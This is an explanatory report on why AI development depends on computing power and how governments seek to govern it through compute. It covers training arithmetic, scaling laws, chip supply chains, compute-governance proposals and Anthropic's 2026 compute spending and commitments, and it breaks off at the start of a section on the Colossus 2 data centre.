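# Compute as a policy lever: why AI development depends on computing power, and how governments have sought access to it

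## What computing power is and why AI development depends on it

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of machines to do arithmetic. Developers use very large amounts of it to build an AI model, and the model uses more every time somebody runs it. A handful of firms make the specialised chips that provide compute, and the chips run in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Governments that want to speed up, slow down or supervise AI therefore try to do so through compute. They restrict exports of chips, buy machines for their own researchers, and write laws that apply only to models whose training took more than a stated amount of compute.

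*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes three technical inputs to AI development: data, which a system learns from; algorithms, the procedures by which it learns; and compute, which carries out those procedures. Skilled people have to supply and combine all three. Unlike data and algorithms, compute is a physical thing, with a price, a location and electricity costs.

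### Units and machines

The amount of computation that goes into an AI model is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, which measures how fast a chip, or a building full of chips, can work.

An AI chip is a processor designed to perform enormous numbers of these operations side by side. Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, are the best known. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has become a yardstick: its peak speed is about 990 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and analysts convert mixed collections of chips into "H100-equivalents" in order to compare them. The 16 bits matter, because a chip works faster on shorter, less exact numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need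 to know about AI chips*, halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI hardware and training.)

Training a large model takes a cluster of thousands of chips working on one job over very fast links, and keeping them all busy is difficult. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a family of language models whose parameters it released for free. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100 chips in one building, and the largest model used up to 16,384 of them. The engineers had to split the model and the data across the chips in four different ways at once, placing the parts that exchange the most information inside the same eight-chip server. Even so, each chip spent much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Meta's utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieved,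 was 38–43%. Moving from 8,192 chips to 16,384 lowered it from 43% to 41%, because each chip had less work to do between exchanges.

### The arithmetic of a training run

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Text enters the formula as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and the computer measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

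The cost of doing so follows a simple rule. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which is 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the formula, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls this the standard approximation and applies it to some fifteen openly released models. Most leading companies no longer publish the two numbers that the rule requires, but Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

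6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same. 16,384 H100s at 990 trillion FLOP/s each have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster delivers about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing Meta's figure by that speed gives 5.8 million seconds, or about 68 days. A single H100 at the same utilisation would need about 3,000 years.

A real run takes more calendar time because machines break. Meta attributed 148 interruptions during the run to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the memory attached to them. The rule also covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. It leaves out earlier experiments and the later rounds of training that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant.

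One refinement is important for newer models. In a "mixture-of-experts" design, only part of the model works on any given token, so the rule should count the active parameters and ignore the rest. *ÜberWeb* includes an example, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters of which 13 billion are active. It learned from 17 trillion tokens. Its size and its reading are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, but its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twenty-ninth as much. (The comparison concerns cost only. It does not settle which model is better.)

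### Running the model

Once training is over, the parameters stay fixed, and using the model requires only the forward part of the calculation. This is called inference, and it takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that running 1.56 billion tokens through a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in its experiments took 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 140 billion FLOP per token.

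Inference with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 810 billion FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train it, but users generate a lot of tokens. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so whatever the model's size, inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used more than that in one month, 60 trillion tokens of input and output combined.

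Training is no longer the main use of AI compute, and may never have been. Sastry and colleagues collected older estimates of the share that goes to inference: Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its machine-learning workload, Nvidia at 80–90%, and Google at 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021. Those figures include search ranking, translation and other services that predate chatbots, so they are weak evidence of how an AI company today divides its own chips between training and inference.

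Two developments have since pushed up demand for inference. The first is reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024. They write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and every step is made of tokens at the usual price. Developers accept the expense because the extra steps improve results. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best models have gained 14 points a year on the organization's index of combined benchmark scores since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

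The other development is the agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reading the results as it goes. An agent may run for hours, and several may work on the same task. It also has a long context, meaning the files, instructions and earlier steps it must take into account. The 2-FLOP rule omits the computation needed to relate each new token to that context, which grows with the context's length. For Llama 3.1 405B, the published dimensions imply about 8 million extra FLOP per new token for each token already in the context. This adds about 8% to the computation for a new token when the context is 8,000 tokens long, and about 130% at 128,000 tokens, the model's maximum.

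Running a model depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic. A model reads its input all at once, and the chips' calculating speed limits how fast it can do this. It writes its output one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the parameters and stored notes on the context from memory, so the usual limit is how fast memory can deliver data. Providers reduce this problem by serving hundreds of users from each fetch of the parameters, but every user's notes are different, and with long contexts the notes dominate memory use. Epoch AI modelled all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It estimated that they could write about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input.

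Demand for AI inference has been growing quickly from a large base. Google (2025) reported in October of that year that it was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 500 million a second. By May 2026 its rate was 1.2 billion a second. At that time, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide demand was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a given model was growing 3.4-fold. Both estimates are rough, and token counts are an inexact measure because a token from a small model costs far less than one from a large model. Newer chips with faster memory and better connections have helped capacity grow. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents was rising 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing speed was rising 2.6-fold. This gap suggests that FLOP/s alone is not an adequate measure of chips for inference.

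### Why developers keep scaling up

Developers train models as large as 405 billion parameters because language models improve predictably with scale. Researchers began to measure this carefully in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published what they called scaling laws. They found that a model's error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as its parameters, data and training compute grow. The relation is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same percentage. Returns diminish predictably, since each further cut takes ten times as much compute as the last.

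In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their evidence included a direct comparison of two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives training figures showing that the two used similar amounts of computing power. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times the data, and it performed better on a wide range of tests.

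| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1.2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 39 |

Meta used the same method to choose the size of its 2024 model. Its researchers trained many small models, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, at compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. At each budget, they plotted error against model size and got a U-shaped curve whose lowest point marked the best size for that budget. They then extended the trend to a budget 3,800 times larger than the largest test, which pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and built a model very close to those figures.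 A related forecast of the finished model's score on a science-question benchmark was only slightly too low. Such accurate predictions from small experiments make it easier to commit 16,000 chips for months.

The model size that makes the best use of training compute may be too large for a product, because larger models take more compute to run. Developers therefore sometimes train a smaller model on more data, which uses extra compute in training but reduces the compute needed for inference. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter model on about 15 trillion tokens, far past the optimum for training alone.

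Scaling laws forecast a model's error in predicting text. Its ability at a particular task is harder to forecast because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, it may improve suddenly or at an unexpected moment. Nothing guarantees that the trend scaling laws describe will continue, but companies have behaved as though it will. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, those at or near the highest level of capability, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (with a range of four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. It puts Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is thirteen times as much as Llama 3.1 405B and some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

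Better hardware accounts for a minority of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined peak speed of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Peak speed also overstates performance in practice, since real jobs achieve only part of it. If compute per training run grows fivefold a year while the price of compute falls by a third, spending per run has to grow about 3.4 times a year, which is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 3.5 times for training costs. Much of the money has gone into larger machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on more than 500 clusters, found that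 growth in training compute had relied mainly on such machines, the biggest of which by then had more than 100,000 chips. The largest known site now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

### What better algorithms contribute

If better methods could replace chips, spending so much on compute would make little sense, and compute would be a poor target for regulation. Developers have made large savings through better designs, cleaner data and cheaper ways of serving models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, assembled historical prices for running benchmarks and found that the cost of reaching a given score had been falling five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Chip improvements of 50% a year can explain only a small part of that. Most of the fall must come from smaller and better-trained models, more efficient software and,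 perhaps, thinner profit margins. The prices alone do not show how much each contributed.

But the same paper notes that much of the progress in the best results came from using more expensive models. Both findings can be true because an efficiency gain lowers the cost of matching last year's best model and also lets a company with a very large cluster build a better model than anyone could before. As long as more compute still helps, a developer with both the new method and the most chips stays ahead of one with only the method. For example, Llama 3's architecture was nearly the same as its predecessor's, and Meta credited the improvement to better and more varied data and greater scale. The largest Llama 3 model took almost fifty times the training compute of the largest Llama 2.

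Researchers also need compute to discover new algorithms. They test an idea by training models with it, often at several sizes, and Sastry and colleagues note that some effects show up only in large models. Cheaper inference tends to increase use, since tasks that were once too expensive to give to a model become worthwhile. So far, efficiency gains have not reduced the industry's total demand for compute.

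### Who makes the chips

The supply of AI chips depends on a short chain of companies, several with few or no rivals, and output can grow only as fast as the slowest of them expands. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, designing a leading chip takes a year or more at firms with tens of thousands of employees. All of these designers except Huawei send their plans to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. This memory is the most expensive component, and in late 2025 it was perhaps the tightest bottleneck. TSMC and the memory makers depend on equipment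 suppliers, above all ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for roughly half of the units and more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. Huawei, which has relied on a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls cut it off from TSMC, had about 6% of the chips in 2025. Ownership is more spread out than production. Epoch AI also estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total, with the rest going to smaller developers and to uses such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

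### The argument for governing AI through compute

In a 2024 paper that remains the fullest statement of why these facts should interest governments, Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to regulate than data, algorithms or talent.

Compute is detectable because large clusters need permits, power lines and a great deal of money. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same chip time at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, which makes algorithms much harder to restrict. The paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas nobody has a good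 way to count talent. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a rule that binds very few companies can affect the whole market.

According to the same paper, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. A rule limited to these chips need not affect phones, laptops or games consoles.

The paper acknowledges that detection has limits. A satellite image can reveal a data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model, answering customers' queries or forecasting the weather. To find out, someone has to inspect the workload or rely on the operator's reports. Training compute is also a less reliable guide to what a model can do than it was in 2024. Officials can still calculate how much computing power went into training a model, but a reasoning model's performance also depends on how long the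 user lets it run before answering.

The paper argues that these four properties could let governments use compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement. For visibility, cloud companies could report very large training jobs, or states could keep a registry of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute, for instance by subsidising university researchers or withholding chips from a rival country. Enforcement means using control of the hardware to ensure that rules are followed. Its more speculative forms include chips that cannot connect into large clusters, chips that stop working when a licence lapses, and training runs that start only if several parties approve. The paper presents these as possibilities, and its authors disagree about which would be desirable.

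Most product regulation waits until something is on sale. The authors would intervene earlier, before a model exists, because a finished model is much harder to contain than the machines that made it. Training takes thousands of chips in one place, but a single copy may run on a few dozen, and thieves or the developer itself may spread copies around the world. If a model could do serious harm in the wrong hands, training may be the last point at which a government can reliably find it. This argument is persuasive for a small class of very capable models with severe risks. It is much weaker for ordinary commercial AI, and the authors themselves would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

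*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, has nineteen authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI. That company has an interest in how governments regulate its competitors. The authors raise this point themselves in a summary of the paper and call readers' suspicion "healthy". The paper also discusses, over many pages, how its proposals could go wrong.

One danger is to privacy. Monitoring what people compute can expose personal information and trade secrets, and a government office that collects such reports becomes a target for spies. Another danger is concentrated power. An authority that can grant or refuse access to large amounts of compute controls a resource that much of the economy may come to need. Companies may try to capture that authority, or officials may use it against opponents. To limit these dangers, the authors propose that rules exempt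 small-scale and non-AI computing, collect as little information as possible, be reviewed at least once a year, and include safeguards such as appeal to the courts.

Their remaining warning is that compute needs are falling, a problem that better-drafted rules do less to solve. Each year a given level of capability takes fewer operations, and each operation costs less. If developers also learn to train one model across many small sites, which was not practical for large models in 2024, they could stop needing the giant data centres that make training easy to detect. Some models never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, under a third of GPT-3's total. Modifying an existing model can take even less compute. The paper cites researchers who stripped the safety training from a Llama 2 model with one GPU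 and $200.

How much this matters depends on what a government is worried about. If it worries about the most capable models at any given time, compute should remain a useful policy lever for as long as greater scale keeps improving models, because the most capable ones will keep coming from the few companies with the largest clusters. If it worries about a fixed level of ability, such as real help in designing a pathogen, controlling compute only delays the spread of that ability. A few years after the first large developer reaches that level, many others will be able to afford it. Sastry and colleagues accept this, but argue that society should use the delay, and the large machines it can still govern, to build defences against the models that will later run on machines it can't govern.

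## What one AI company pays for compute: Anthropic's 2026 accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. US law requires a company to publish its accounts and main contracts before such a sale. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it over the following weeks. Earlier figures for frontier developers' compute spending came largely from leaks and outside estimates.

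### Compute against revenue

Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute spending was therefore 55% of revenue, down from about twice revenue a year earlier, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

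| Period in 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | about 71% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter | about $17 billion | nearly $10 billion | a little under 60% |

The second-quarter figures are from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus those amounts. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, gives the third-quarter compute figure and puts the company's spending for all of 2023 at $433 million.

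The share fell and then rose because Anthropic books capacity long before it knows what it will sell. In the spring, revenue grew much faster than the cost of chips it had already reserved. Over the summer revenue grew by about 45%, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers a disappointing quarter, while compute costs rose by roughly three-quarters. (The company's first-half loss of about $80 billion has little to do with any of this. Its rising share value increased the paper value of notes that convert into shares. Mowshowitz puts cash flow for the half at plus $3.9 billion.)

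Running the models for customers took $2.4 billion in the first half, by the account of Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That is 27% of the compute bill and 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Most of the rest went to research and development, as Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, also found. (Kahn's figure for research compute, $9.7 billion, exceeds the company's whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research costs.)

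These proportions look very different from cloud companies' older estimates, in which inference took 60–90% of AI computing. Part of the difference may come from how computing is labelled, since research also uses a lot of inference to have models write artificial training data and attempt practice tasks. Still, Anthropic's customers pay far more than it costs to serve them, and the company spends much of the surplus on developing its next models.

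### The price of a training run

A simple formula turns training compute into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, use this version:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour, so the division gives the number of chip-hours. An H100 with a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s and 40% utilisation completes about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour. At that rate, the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B took about 27 million chip-hours, which comes to about $53 million at $2 an hour.

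The estimated cost depends heavily on the inputs. It is $40 million at a rental price of $1.50 and $80 million at $3. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost. Meta used its own cluster, so a rental price is only a stand-in for what it paid. Under the same assumptions, Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest AI training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5-fold a year implies that a frontier run costs about twelve times as much as one two years earlier.

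Even so, the final run is a small part of what a developer spends on research compute. The rest goes to experiments, generating synthetic data and models the company never releases. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
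|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the share documents and estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They matched each spending period with models released one quarter later, since a company pays for compute months before a release. They then applied the formula, assuming $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour and 15–35% utilisation for the main part of training. To see how much errors in these assumptions could affect the estimates, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values.

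The resulting ranges are wide. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6% to 24%, though this understates the true figure because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers only services it bought from others and leaves out the hardware it owns. The percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending.

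If AI companies spend most of their money finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others should be able to build a similar model for a fraction of the cost. It can read published papers, study a rival's product or train on its output (distillation). Followers should then devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question. The totals are perhaps more informative than the percentages, since MiniMax spent about a thirty-fifth of what OpenAI did and still brought a range of models to market.

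### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's largest fixed obligations are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The payments run to 2033 for Google and Microsoft and to 2036 for Amazon. Anthropic must pay for capacity as the suppliers deliver it, whether or not it uses the chips. It can end one of these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

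The agreement with SpaceX is easier to cancel. Elon Musk's rocket company now owns xAI, and in May 2026 it began renting capacity in its Colossus data centres to Anthropic. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). Further deals have since raised the total to as much as $120.5 billion. Zinner calculates that payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the summer. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore drop the capacity if demand weakened, and SpaceX could take it back for its own models.

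Press reports of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely because journalists have added different things together. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (2026) attributes the $517 billion figure to a September article in The Information, so it predates the public filing. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* gives the often repeated figure of $637 billion without a clear breakdown. That figure matches the sum of Kahn's cloud total and the chip leases of a little over $160 billion that Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026) reports from a draft of the prospectus. The largest total, $900.9 billion, comes from an amendment of 10 November described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

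| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $475 billion | Those minimums (in their October version), the full SpaceX rental, and contracts with the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts with various providers, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for Google TPU capacity due in 2028–2031 |
| $637 billion | Apparently the $475 billion of cloud contracts plus leases of TPUs |
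| $750 billion | Cloud contracts, chip leases and, in the draft, up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations to 2045, most but not all of them for compute |

Only the $276 billion is clearly owed regardless of how much compute Anthropic uses. Kahn describes the $475 billion as a minimum, but it includes the whole SpaceX rental, which either side can end early. Zinner warns against adding the disclosed sums together, since some are minimums, some can be cancelled and some depend on future deliveries. The leases probably contain further fixed payments, so the total Anthropic must pay is likely to be higher than $276 billion.

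The timing of the payments matters more than their total. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so it could get through that year without growing. From then until the end of 2030, the obligations average about $117 billion a year, which requires much higher revenue.

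Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments. Roughly 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June. The company has begun offering discounts to customers who commit to fixed minimum payments for several years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. He said that ordering too little computing power would send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay.

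### Suppliers, rivals and investors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft own part of Anthropic, sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these companies need chips for their own AI products and could serve themselves first. It also warns that they can learn from its orders how its business is doing.

Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, and some of their money comes back to them as payment for compute. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. Amazon bought $5 billion and promised up to $15 billion, released in steps of $5 billion as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity. The agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own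 limit.

Broadcom, a chip company that profits from TPU sales, leases equipment to Anthropic and will lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. The interest is added to the debt instead of falling due in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At 9% interest, a dollar borrowed and left unpaid for five years becomes a debt of about $1.54.

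Anthropic has tried to avoid depending on any one supplier. It has spent years on software that moves work between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. It has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the machines. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The programme gives Anthropic more control over where its compute comes from but adds to its fixed costs.

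### How much of the world's compute is left

For now, the largest developers can grow by taking a bigger share of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's total, but their frontier AI divisions may have used only half of that. Epoch AI therefore estimates that the five leading developers together had less than half of the world's total. The OpenAI figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. The Anthropic figure relies partly on an internal memo by OpenAI, a competitor.

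OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, which gives them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their capacity can't grow much faster than the world's supply of chips. Chip output shows no sign of quadrupling each year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

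To keep up fourfold growth at that point, the whole industry would have to raise its spending about 3.1-fold a year if chips became 30% more cost-effective annually. That is roughly their historical rate, though the pace has been faster since 2023. Epoch AI suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, a little under 1% of world output. Two years of such growth would bring spending to about $9.5 trillion, which Epoch AI argues would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically. A slowdown would weaken the growth in compute that has driven much of recent progress, but progress would continue because chips would keep improving and companies would keep adding them.

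### Whether money is the limit

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that the largest AI developers are unlikely, in the near term, to run short of finance before they run short of chips to rent. It uses Anthropic as its test case. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised sales were below $9 billion, the company announced a $50 billion building programme. Within months, investors had committed to lend nearly that much.

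Most of the money came through a company whose only purpose is to own the machines. It borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold. Broadcom also covers most of the lenders' remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, but not on the other $4.5 billion.

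The interest rates partly reflect how risky lenders think Anthropic is. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, and the unprotected portion pays 8.5%. Broadcom's promise explains only part of the gap, because the protected lenders also get their money first. Other lenders supplied $15.2 billion for five data centres, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the tenant, Fluidstack, fails to pay.

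This is good evidence that lenders will finance a young company's compute, but weaker evidence that they trust the company itself, because Broadcom's credit backs most of the debt for the machines. The guarantors also sell the equipment, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt them at the same time as Anthropic. Revenue growth makes borrowing easier for now. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annual sales rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August.

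Anthropic's share sale in November exceeded the company's proposal of 825 million shares at $70–78 each. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that buyers had taken 1.127 billion shares at $83, or about $93.5 billion in total. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) had already called the sale a record at $81.3 billion, before the banks used their option to buy more shares. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors were evidently eager to back a leading developer, but this is little evidence of how easily smaller companies can borrow to build data centres. Finance looks more likely to become a constraint later in the decade, when further growth would take trillions of dollars a year.

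### What this means for new entrants and governments

A well-funded start-up can afford the $53 million to train a good model, and MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million a year on compute for research. Competing for the best model costs far more. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent more than $250 million on compute every week, and it has reserved capacity years ahead from the suppliers a newcomer would approach. Epoch AI found that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and attributed the tight supply mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. A newcomer without the backing of a wealthy supplier would pay more for both chips and loans.

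The accounts support the argument that compute gives governments a practical way to intervene in AI development. Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, gets its computing power through a handful of contracts, so a rule that binds Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX would cover most of it. Securities law has already forced the disclosure of prices, dates and cancellation terms that no AI law required. But it does this only when a company sells shares to the public, and dollar amounts don't show which models the chips trained.

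The same contracts would make some rules expensive to obey. If a government delayed a model's release or paused large training runs, Anthropic would lose revenue but still owe most of its minimum payments, which gives it a strong reason to resist such a rule or ask for compensation. Competition authorities face a related difficulty, because the investments that tie Anthropic to its rivals also pay for much of the compute it uses to compete with them.

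## Building a gigawatt data centre: Colossus 2 in Memphis

Some of the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceX are at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Work on the site began in early 2025, a year before SpaceX bought xAI. The combined company's AI business, SpaceXAI, also trains its Grok models there.

Epoch AI keeps a database of 96 large AI data centres and estimates that Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.112 million Nvidia H100 chips, more than any other known site. (Epoch AI's summary dashboard lists 1.5 million, which does not match the group's own chip counts.) The site ranks second by electrical power. Its computing equipment can draw 946 megawatts (MW), compared with 1,037 MW at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity despite drawing less power because its Nvidia chips do more computation per watt.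 For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

### What the site consists of

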